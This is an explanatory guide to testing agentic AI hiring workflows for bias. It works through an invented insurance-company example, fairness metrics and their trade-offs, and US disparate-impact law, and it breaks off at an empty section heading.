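# Bias and fairness testing for agentic AI workflows: defining bias in context, stress testing and remediation

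## How an agentic workflow reaches a decision and where bias can enter

Bias testing checks whether a decision system treats people differently, or gives them different results, according to characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Employers, lenders and hospitals have used scoring software for years, and many bias tests assume the software takes in one record and returns one score. Organisations now also use language models for this work. An agent is a language model set up to take steps towards a goal, such as calling tools or making decisions, and not only to answer questions. In an agentic workflow, one or more agents carry out successive steps that lead to a decision or action, with or without human review.

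Definitions of an agent vary in strictness. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that acts without step-by-step human instruction, breaks a goal into sub-tasks and uses tools such as databases to complete them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, requires a stored state, tools, a policy for choosing actions, and an environment that can change while the agent works. Under this stricter definition, a fixed chain of summarising and scoring steps is not an agent. The distinction matters when interpreting the evidence because much of the published research tests a single model call or a fixed chain.

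### A hiring example

Take an invented insurance company that wants to hire claims handlers. It receives 400 applications and has time to interview 40 people.

An extraction agent opens each application, calls a parsing tool that turns the CV into fields (employers, dates, qualifications) and writes a short summary. A scoring agent retrieves the job criteria from the company's document store and gives the application a score from 0 to 100. Applications below 50 go straight to rejection. If an application scores 50 or more but something is missing or unclear, an enquiry agent may email the applicant a question, and it closes the file if no answer arrives within seven days. This agent also keeps notes that persist from one hiring round to the next. A ranking agent then sorts the remaining applications, marks the top 40 as the shortlist and drafts rejection emails for everyone else. A recruiter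 reviews the shortlist. She can open the rejected files, but the process doesn't require her to.

A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Women among the 400 applicants are one such group. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. A two-year gap in a CV is a proxy for sex if more women than men in the pool took time out to raise children.

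Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. If the scoring agent consistently gives the same application 72 under the name Thomas Baker and 66 under the name Tariq Hussain, the difference suggests disparate treatment. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a rule that deducts ten points for any career gap applies to everyone but may screen out far more women than men. The theory's current status in US employment law is a separate question, but under it an employer can defend the rule as job-related and necessary to the business.

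### From application to shortlist

Bias can first enter through the parsing tool. Suppose the parser recognises British qualifications but leaves the field blank for many foreign ones. A person could fill in the blank, but if the scoring agent treats it as "no qualification" and the workflow rejects everyone who scores below 50, applicants educated abroad are rejected. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) argues from a review of literature and regulation that a parser can be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. The parts often come from different vendors, so perhaps nobody has tested them together.

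The extraction agent passes its summary to the next agent, and the summary's wording can carry bias even when its facts are right. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four older, mostly small models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The three factual sentences in each summary stayed largely stable, but the fourth, which judged the applicant's fit for the job, sometimes changed with the name. For one chief executive post, the same applicant had "the ability to direct staff" under one name and simply "staff management" under another.

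Nghiem and colleagues then had a second model score the applicants from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés directly, its scores differed by two points or more across the eight names in 5.4% of cases. That share rose to 14.0% when it was given only the judging sentence, but fell back to 5.9% with the full summary. So the facts mostly steadied the score, although less so where the judging sentence had varied most. No racial or gender group consistently gained from the judging sentence, but an individual applicant could still receive a lower score because of it.

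At the scoring step, the model's learned associations affect the score. Language models learn from large collections of human writing, which contain stereotypes and traces of past inequality. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls training data the primary source of bias in these models and cites a 2024 audit in which older text-matching models favored résumés with White-associated names over Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that small open models have a pattern of internal activity that tracks expertise, and showed that altering it changes hiring decisions. Accepted candidates scored higher on this measure in Gemma models, but in Llama-3-8B rejected candidates often scored higher.

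Results for current models look quite different from the 85% figure. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found that adding names or stated demographic details to 572 CVs had no statistically significant effect on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol assigned. It did find significant effects, of at most 0.37 points out of 100, in JEV, a compact model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of text. These results are a reason not to assume that every current model carries a large racial penalty, but they don't clear a whole workflow, because the tests used single scoring calls with no memory, messages or routing.

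The wording of the prompt can also affect bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that differed only in subtle sociocultural markers irrelevant to the job. Ideally, all 41 résumés for a given job would tie for the top score, and each would beat its neutral version in half of their head-to-head comparisons. The models deviated more from this ideal when they scored and shortlisted résumés than when they compared two directly, and asking them for a rationale tended to increase the bias. So if the insurance company adds "explain your score" to the scoring prompt for transparency, it needs to test the workflow with that instruction included. The study also shows that deleting names is a weak safeguard, because proxies remain in the text.

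Retrieved documents can introduce a rule that nobody chose for this vacancy. For example, the document store might hold the current job criteria and an old memo praising claims handlers with "unbroken service". If the scoring agent retrieves both, it may mark down career gaps. This can happen without any change to the model, the prompt or the applications, so a test that supplies the criteria by hand would miss the problem.

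The next step is routing, the rules or choices that send an application down one path or another. The enquiry agent gives some applicants a chance to complete an incomplete application by a deadline, which they may miss. Applicants below 50 don't get that chance. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) shows that procedure can change which applications advance even when the model stays the same. It compares a single screening call with an exchange between an agent for the employer and an agent for the candidate. The exchange raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5, and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Opus 4.7. It also rejected some applications that the single call had advanced, and no change to the single call's pass mark reproduced its choices. The comparison does not show which groups benefit. Still, an employer that tests the single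 call and then deploys the exchange has not tested the procedure it uses.

The enquiry agent's memory can carry a prejudice from one vacancy to the next. A recruiter might remark that hires from a certain college never stay, and the agent might retrieve that remark months later. If most of the college's students are Black, the college is a proxy for race. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 interactions with agents built from six models and three memory systems. They rewrote some of the users' ordinary requests to include a prejudiced anecdote, and every 20 interactions they had the agents make decisions about matters such as salaries or creditworthiness. Bias grew over the run and spread to unrelated subjects. Because the researchers planted the anecdotes, the experiment shows that memory can amplify and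 spread bias, but not how often this happens in a real office.

By the time the ranking agent sorts the files, all of these effects are combined in one number. Pesare and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that a biased intermediate step can shape the result in ways that a check on the final output cannot reverse. The recruiter faces roughly this problem, because an applicant whose chances the parser ruined at the first step never appears on her list.

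Her own judgement may also follow the ranking. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, cites a user experiment in which AI recommendations influenced how people assessed candidates. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) cite earlier work in which algorithmic risk scores changed human decisions and worsened racial disparities. Screen design also has an influence. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two commercial recruitment platforms, found that the software presented algorithmic assessments as the default. Human review therefore needs testing too, since it cannot be assumed to correct the other steps.

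### What a system says and what it does

Bias can cause harm through what a system says or what it does. Researchers call the first representational harm, which includes stereotyping and misrepresentation, and the second allocational harm, which concerns who gets jobs, loans, care and other resources. The ranking agent would cause representational harm if its rejection emails praised women for being "supportive" and men for being "decisive", and allocational harm if it left a qualified woman off the shortlist.

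One kind of bias can contribute to the other. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how skewed training data can lead models to encode assumptions about who is qualified or creditworthy, and cites evidence that models can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. But each kind can also occur without the other, as when a biased score leads to a polite, neutral rejection email.

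The best-known tests measure the first kind. Each item in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes two people, followed by a question that invites a stereotype. In one item, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are organising a book club, and the model must say which of them was forgetful. With no further information, the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the younger person had forgotten some names, so the correct answer becomes the 22-year-old. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's published test report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 100% accuracy on the ambiguous questions and 89.9% on those with the missing fact added. The model's errors leaned almost equally towards and away from stereotypes.

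This is a good result, but we can infer little from it about the insurance company's shortlist. The ranking agent must give 40 places to 40 people, so it has no "unknown" option. BBQ states the relevant characteristic openly, whereas an application may reveal it only through a name, a college or a turn of phrase. And when places are scarce, a tiny difference in score can decide the outcome. If one place remains, an applicant with 71.2 gets it over an applicant with 71.0.

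Cyberey and colleagues measured this last effect in ten open models from 2023 and 2024. They built pools of eight candidates, one from each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and selected the highest-scoring. The gap between groups' average scores barely predicted the gap in who got selected (a correlation of 0.13), while a measure based on the candidates' ranking predicted it well (0.86). If an average score can miss unequal selection within the same hiring task, a quiz about a book club, which is further removed from hiring decisions, is even less suited to detecting it.

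*Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a similar mismatch outside hiring. The model that appeared least biased on contrived "trick tests" was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased in realistic long-form writing. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "masking" for even-handed text that hides uneven decisions, though the models tested did not show it in the predicted form. Neither these findings nor Mythos 5.1's BBQ score shows whether the model would rank applicants fairly, so the employer has to test its decisions directly.

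### Why a disparity is not yet proof

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes, scores, errors or treatment, whatever its cause or legal status. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the insurance company, and 17 women and 23 men reach the shortlist. The gap could come from a biased model, a faulty parser, a real difference in relevant experience among this year's applicants, or chance. A random draw of 40 names from this pool would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in ten.

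Language models add their own randomness, because the same input can produce different outputs. Privacy International saw identical CVs receive different scores from the same algorithm on the platforms it tested. In the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, CVs that GPT-6 Luna had ranked in its top five dropped out of the top five between 24.5% and 50.0% of the time when a demographic cue was added, depending on the cue. But when the researchers reran the unchanged CVs, an average of 29.6% of the places on Luna's usual shortlist went to different CVs. An auditor who ran each version once could easily mistake this instability for discrimination. Noise on this scale can also hide a real effect, and Ul Haq and colleagues caution that their null results do not show an absence of bias.

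Equal totals do not rule out bias. If changing the name on an application helps some women and hurts others, the two groups can have equal totals even though individual applicants lose a place because of their names.

A disparity does justify a closer look at each step of the workflow. Suppose the company's records show that 118 women and 122 men scored 50 or more, and that 85 women and 115 men remained after the enquiry agent finished. The ranking agent and the recruiter then shortlisted one in five of each group. The final count of 17 women and 23 men is unremarkable, but the enquiry step closed 33 women's files and 7 men's, a difference that would very rarely happen by chance. Even this does not prove unlawful discrimination. The company has to find out who received questions and why, whether career gaps triggered them, whether replies were lost, and whether anything about the job justifies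 a seven-day deadline.

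## Defining bias for one particular workflow

Whether the 33 closed files count as bias depends on how the insurance company has defined bias. Google's *Product Fairness Testing for Developers*, a tutorial, defines algorithmic unfairness as "unjust or prejudicial treatment of people" related to characteristics such as race, income or gender. A broad definition like this isn't enough to run a test, because it doesn't specify which decision to look at, whom to compare, or how large a gap matters.

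The company has to decide which decision it is testing, who is affected, which groups it will compare, which error does the most harm, what counts as one case, which fairness measure to use, how large a gap triggers action, and who signs off. It should write down the answers before it sees any results, because there are so many fairness measures that someone who chooses afterwards can usually find one the system passes.

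Most of these measures come from research on statistical scoring software in lending and criminal justice. They can also be used for agents, because calculating them requires only decisions, groups and sometimes outcomes, but the error rates of those older systems do not carry over to agents.

### The decision, the people and the groups

In the insurance workflow, the decision to test is whether an application reaches the shortlist at all, with a separate count for each exit. Besides the shortlist, the workflow turns people away when an application scores below 50 and when the enquiry agent closes a file, and those exits are just as final for the applicant. If the company tested only the last steps, it would find that one in five women and one in five men go through, and it might stop testing.

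US practice also starts from the whole process. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal employment discrimination law, and its guidelines compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group's cases that receive the favourable decision. Adverse impact is a shortfall in that rate large enough to meet a chosen threshold. Under the guidelines (2024 edition), an employer examines the components of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows adverse impact. If it doesn't, the agencies usually take no action over individual components. That policy covers enforcement, and a company has reason to go further. Even if the ranking agent had favoured women and evened the shortlist to 20 women and 20 men, the enquiry step would still have closed 33 women's files.

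The people affected include everyone who starts an application, and arguably some who never do. The EEOC says even a small difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact if an employer has discouraged one group disproportionately. The count should therefore include applicants who give up after reading the enquiry agent's email.

US guidance sets a minimum for which groups to check. Under the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), larger employers should check each job at least once a year for each sex and each racial or ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce. The guidelines do not cover age or disability, which other laws protect, so the company has to add them.

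The definition also has to cover combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, written for state agencies, describes a system with no overall gender bias and no overall race bias that still disadvantages women of colour. Suppose a system shortlists 8 of 100 White men, 12 of 100 White women, 12 of 100 Black men and 8 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 10% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants, but Black women are shortlisted at two-thirds the rate of White women or Black men.

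Results from numbers this small could easily be due to chance. The Virginia guidebook recommends at least 100 cases per group, but few hiring rounds would attract 100 Black women. The company can combine several rounds for the same job, which the EEOC guidelines permit when one round is too small to be reliable, or it can submit test applications of its own.

### The error that does most harm

For this employer, rejecting a qualified applicant is a worse error than shortlisting an unqualified one. The rejected applicant loses a chance at the job, and the company never finds out, because it doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed. Shortlisting an unqualified applicant takes an hour of the recruiter's time.

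In other workflows, a "positive" is the unfavourable outcome. In fraud detection, for example, it is an accusation, and the Virginia guidebook warns that the system could falsely flag one group more than another. Any definition of bias therefore has to state which outcome is favourable, or two people can compute a "false positive rate" and mean opposite things.

### Counting job by job

In this workflow, a case is one application for one vacancy, followed from submission to shortlist. A case covers the whole application rather than a single model call because an application may pass through a dozen calls, but the applicant receives one result.

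The company should also compare groups within each job. Suppose it recruits for warehouses as well as finance, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of work:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Finance jobs | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

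The pooled figure shows no disparity, even though the individual jobs have severe disparities in opposite directions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data from older screening software, where acceptable pooled rates hid adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions.

Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has. If warehouse jobs take 80% of everyone and finance jobs take 20% of everyone, but 150 of group A's 200 applicants choose the warehouse and 150 of group B's choose finance, then A's pooled rate is 65% and B's is 35%. Nobody treated the groups differently within a job. (Why group B applies mostly for the harder jobs to get, or whether a recruiting advert steered it there, may still deserve a look.)

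Results can be split only so far before the groups become too small to measure bias. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure needs only a count of who applied and who got through:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

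Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC makes two exceptions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers. The insurance company's figures show why the second exception exists.

| Step | Women who continue | Men who continue | Impact ratio |
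|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 118 of 200 (59.0%) | 122 of 200 (61.0%) | 0.97 |
| Enquiry | 85 of 118 (72.0%) | 115 of 122 (94.3%) | 0.76 |
| Ranking and review | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 23 of 115 (20.0%) | 1.00 |
| Whole workflow | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 23 of 200 (11.5%) | 0.74 |

The whole workflow fails the rule with a ratio of 0.74. If one woman had taken one man's place, the shortlist would have held 18 women and 22 men, and the workflow would have passed with a ratio of 0.82.

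The step ratios multiply to give the total ratio, which matters more as workflows get longer. Four steps, each with a ratio of 0.93 against the same group, would all pass comfortably, but their combined ratio is 0.75.

An impact ratio can also make a disparity look small when nearly everyone passes. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass a check, the ratio is 0.95, although the second group fails twice as often. At the enquiry step, the ratio of 0.76 already looks bad, but the difference in closure rates looks much worse, because the agent closed 28% of women's files and 6% of men's.

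More seriously, selection rates ignore who was qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that an organisation could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, and still have equal selection rates (also called demographic parity or statistical parity). This can happen without malice if the system has little data on one group and picks from it almost at random. They add that requiring equal rates would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome it predicts.

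### Error rates and precision

Error measures need a judgement of who was qualified:

true positive rate = qualified people selected ÷ all qualified people

false positive rate = unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people

precision = qualified people selected ÷ all people selected

Hardt and colleagues call a system fair by *equalised odds* if both the true positive rate and the false positive rate are the same in every group. In symbols, with Ŷ for the decision (1 means selected), Y for the truth (1 means qualified) and A for the group:

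P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Their weaker standard, *equal opportunity*, requires this only when Y = 1. It fits the insurance company's worry about missed talent because it compares outcomes only among qualified applicants. With 40 places and perhaps 150 qualified applicants, the overall true positive rate can't exceed 27%, but the company can still check whether qualified women and men get places at the same rate.

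The truth column is the weak point, because if "qualified" means "past recruiters would have interviewed this person", a system can have equal error rates and still reproduce those recruiters' prejudices. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias and give the example of arrest data, which understate offending where police make fewer arrests. Equal overall error rates can also hide differences within subgroups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which examines risk scores for criminal defendants, notes that false positive rates can be equal overall but unequal among people with similar criminal records.

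Precision has a different limitation, because it covers only the people selected. If the ranking agent picked two outstanding women and passed over forty other qualified women, its precision for women would be 100%.

### Fairness to one applicant

All of these are group averages. An individual measure tests whether the system treats one person as it would treat someone relevantly similar, so it needs a definition of "similar". Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable one can be hard to find. The company can't test individual fairness until it has decided whether a claims handler with six years' experience and a two-year gap is similar to one with six unbroken years.

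Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, replace similarity with cause. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here X is everything else the system observes about the person, Ŷ(a) is the decision given the person's actual group, and Ŷ(a′) is the decision if the group had been a′. The equation must hold for every outcome y and every alternative group a′.

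Kusner and colleagues' formal definition holds constant only the things that the characteristic does not cause, so when the characteristic changes, its effects change too. People often simplify this to a less strict version, "change the group and keep everything else the same". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, uses that version in its example of a loan applicant. If the insurance company replaces "Emma" with "James" on an application, the two-year career gap stays. Under the formal definition, the company has to ask whether this applicant would have had the gap as a man. If not, a rule that deducts ten points for gaps fails, even though the name swap doesn't change the score.

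Answering this question requires a causal model, a diagram of what leads to what. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that this means choosing which alternative worlds to consider and deciding how close they are to the real one. Data from the workflow cannot show whether a particular woman would have taken two years off if she had been a man. The name swap needs fewer assumptions, and the company can run it right away. The result is usually reported as the counterfactual flip rate, the share of matched cases in which the decision changes when only the group signal changes. But a system that passes this test can still be biased through proxies that remain in the text. A low flip rate also doesn't show that the system makes good decisions, since a system that rejects everyone has a flip rate of zero.

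Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to equal selection rates (demographic parity). *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two are basically equivalent. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) replies that counterfactual fairness is a causal claim about individuals, while demographic parity is a statistic about groups, and that a system with equal selection rates can easily fail the causal test. The hiring case supports Silva, since equal totals can hide applicants who lose places because of their names.

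### When the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B. The system selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups.

It selects 56 people from group A (48 qualified, 8 unqualified) and 38 from group B (24 qualified, 14 unqualified). The error rates are the same for both groups, so the system satisfies equalised odds. But precision is 48/56, or 86%, for A and 24/38, or 63%, for B, so a recruiter who notices the pattern has a reason to distrust shortlisted people from group B. The impact ratio is 38/56, or 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule.

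The company could try to repair any one of these. The table leaves group A as it is and changes only the selections from group B.

| What the company equalises | Selected from B | B's true / false positive rate | B's precision | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 24 qualified, 14 unqualified | 80% / 20% | 63% | 0.68 |
| Precision and true positive rate | 24 qualified, 4 unqualified | 80% / 6% | 86% | 0.50 |
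| Selection rates (best case) | 30 qualified, 26 unqualified | 100% / 37% | 54% | 1.00 |

Equal precision makes the impact ratio worse, and equal selection rates make precision worse. Better engineering of the cut-off won't remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the reason from the definitions. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

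false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, every term on the right side of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p). That term is 1.5 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so their false positive rates must differ. The rates can match only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the system never selects anyone unqualified or never selects anyone qualified. A system that never selects anyone qualified is no use to an employer.

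Chouldechova was trying to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a statistical tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as White defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. According to the available records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, and when the rates differ like this, a tool whose ratings are equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates for each.

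*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result about scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. It considers three conditions. The first is *calibration* in each group, so that of the people given a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or prediction is perfect.

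With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals p, the share of its members who are qualified. If qualified people average y and unqualified people average x in both groups, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). For group A that means x = 1.5(1 − y), and for group B it means x = 0.43(1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

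Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can be approximately met only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human recruiters as much as to language models. The size of the conflict in practice depends on how much the groups' qualification rates differ. If group B had 57 qualified people instead of 30, the same error rates would give it 84% precision and an impact ratio of 0.97, and nobody would need to choose between the fairness measures.

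### Justifying a choice

I would start with the 60 and the 30, and so should the company.

If "qualified" includes five years of unbroken service, some of the difference between the groups comes from that criterion. Dropping it, if it is unnecessary, may reduce the conflict before anyone has to choose between the sides.

If the difference survives, the next question is who should bear the burden of the system's mistakes. Hardt and colleagues argue that their standards shift the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better information. That suits an employer that can tolerate a few wasted interviews.

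Corbett-Davies and Goel argue against equalising error rates. When groups differ in their true distribution of risk, an accurate system with a single cut-off will produce different error rates, and forcing them to match can mean treating equally risky people differently. They would rather make the risk estimates as accurate as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Their argument is strong where an organisation has good outcome data, but weaker for the insurance company, where a language model scores CVs from 0 to 100 and there is no evidence yet that candidates who score 72 make better claims handlers than those who score 66.

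The company can therefore defend putting the true positive rate first and the impact ratio beside it, and reporting precision without equalising it. Chouldechova reminds us that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so somebody has to take responsibility for this reasoning. The record should include the measures the company decided not to equalise, with their values, so that an applicant or a regulator can see what it gave up.

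The company should choose its threshold with the same care. The Virginia guidebook's examples are an impact ratio of at least 0.85 and gaps in error rates of at most five percentage points. A five-point gap is modest when the rates are 80% and 75%, but when they are 25% and 20% the second group's chances are a fifth lower, so a ratio suits a 40-place shortlist better. The company also needs a significance test to separate a real gap from chance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines behind the 0.8 ratio, but the company can still keep that ratio as its own trigger.

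Whoever signs off must be able to stop the workflow. The Virginia guidebook bars deployment until an agency has remedied any disparity it cannot justify, but that rule has little effect if the only person signing off is the manager whose budget depends on the launch.

### The same choices in lending and triage

Besides approving or refusing a loan, a lender's workflow may set the interest rate and credit limit or ask some applicants for extra documents. Each of these decisions needs its own comparison between groups of applicants for the same loan product. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a serious error, and so is lending to someone who then defaults, because the borrower ends up in debt.

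The sources disagree about how to measure bias. The Virginia guidebook uses loan approvals to illustrate equal selection rates. Hardt and colleagues use them to illustrate equal opportunity, which means that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour one risk cut-off for all, but warn that calibration alone is a poor safeguard. A bank could score people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, the bank might still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

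Kusner and colleagues raise a harder objection, that a lender should not base its decision on the part of an applicant's risk that race helped to cause. If a prejudiced employer refuses someone a job and that person later defaults, the default is real, but race contributed to it. A lender that accepts Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach will usually count that part of the risk. No fairness statistic can settle this disagreement, so the lender should state which position it takes. Its data are also incomplete, because it sees repayment only from people to whom it lent.

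In medical triage, the favourable decision is to see a patient urgently, and the worst error is to leave an urgent patient waiting. Equal selection rates make little sense as the main target because some conditions are more common in some groups. The true positive rate is more useful. It is the share of patients who turned out to need urgent care that the workflow sent straight through. A hospital should compute it separately for complaints such as chest pain and abdominal pain, for the same reason that an employer separates warehouse jobs from finance jobs. It should also check how it established which patients were urgent, since a condition that doctors often miss in women will also be missing from the records.

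Ranking by risk score can also disadvantage groups whose outcomes are harder to predict. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) finds that these groups tend to get less extreme risk estimates, so they are likely to be under-represented when an organisation picks the highest scores. For example, an urgent patient with a sparse medical record might score 60 when an equally urgent patient with a full record scores 90, and so wait behind patients who need care less. In this workflow, a clinical safety lead should sign off, and a single serious missed case should trigger a review even if no ratio has been calculated.

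### A sample definition for the hiring example

For each claims-handler vacancy, the company measures whether each application reaches the 40-person shortlist. It counts everyone who starts an application and records every exit, whether through abandonment, a score below 50, closure by the enquiry agent, ranking or the recruiter's review. It compares women with men, applicants aged 40 and over with younger ones, each racial group that makes up at least 2% of applicants, and each combination of sex and race. It most wants to avoid missing a qualified applicant, meaning one whose application two recruiters, working without names, judged to meet the published criteria. It calculates the impact ratio for the whole workflow and for each exit, combining rounds only for the same job and an unchanged workflow, until each group has at least 100 applicants. Before launch, and after any change to a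 model, prompt, tool or stored document, it also runs 300 qualified past applications through the whole workflow. It tests each one against the same pool of competitors, in versions that differ only in a signal of sex, race, age or disability. The company investigates any impact ratio below 0.85. It suspends the step responsible if a significance test fixed in advance shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for any of three results: an impact ratio below 0.80, a true positive rate for one group below four-fifths of another's, or outcomes that change more often when the signal is changed than when an identical application is resubmitted. The head of recruitment and the company's employment lawyer must both sign the results, and either can keep the workflow switched off.

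## What discrimination law asks of a test

No US federal employment statute requires employers to test their hiring processes for bias. Federal law does let rejected applicants sue, and either side can then use figures like the insurance company's selection rates as evidence. Some states and the European Union go further and specify what organisations must examine, record or disclose. The court cases below concern written exams and older screening software, so applying them to workflows built from language-model agents requires some inference.

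### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Disparate-impact theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. On the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions (Title VII) took effect in 1965, it added two general aptitude tests to the high-school diploma it already required for better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. Employees who had neither the diploma nor the required test scores continued to do those jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids a requirement that excludes Black applicants and has no demonstrated relation to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

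Congress wrote the disparate impact theory into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

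Suppose a woman sues the insurance company because the enquiry agent closed her file. She would point to the gap between women and men at the enquiry step and argue that the seven-day deadline caused it. The company would have to explain why hiring claims handlers requires an answer within seven days. A court might accept a need to fill the posts quickly, but a software default is not a business reason. She could then propose an alternative, such as a fourteen-day deadline with a reminder. The company can test that alternative before anyone sues by counting how many women and men answer in the second week and measuring how long the wait delays the shortlist.

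Title VII makes an exception to the "particular practice" requirement when the claimant shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. The whole process then counts as one practice. If a workflow stores only final decisions, a claimant can make this argument more easily, and the company might then have to justify every step from the parser to the recruiter.

A balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory step in the process either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first step for promotion, and 54% of Black candidates passed it, compared with 80% of White candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White candidates, and argued that this final result was a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4, because Title VII protects individuals, and the people who failed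 the exam had already lost their chance at promotion. An employer therefore can't rely in court on the federal guidelines' preference for looking at the whole process first.

Those guidelines, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, date from 1978. Besides setting out the four-fifths rule, they explain how to validate a selection procedure, or show with evidence that it picks people who can do the job. An employer can show that scores predict later performance, that a test samples the actual work, or that it measures a trait the job needs. During a validation study, the employer should also look for equally good procedures with less adverse impact. The insurance company could compare the scores of the claims handlers it hired with their performance a year later, but a new model or prompt could make the study obsolete.

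Age and disability claims work differently. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity, and the claimant gets no third step. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a requirement can be unlawful because it screens out a single person with a disability, so a good impact ratio doesn't prove that the requirement is lawful.

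### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

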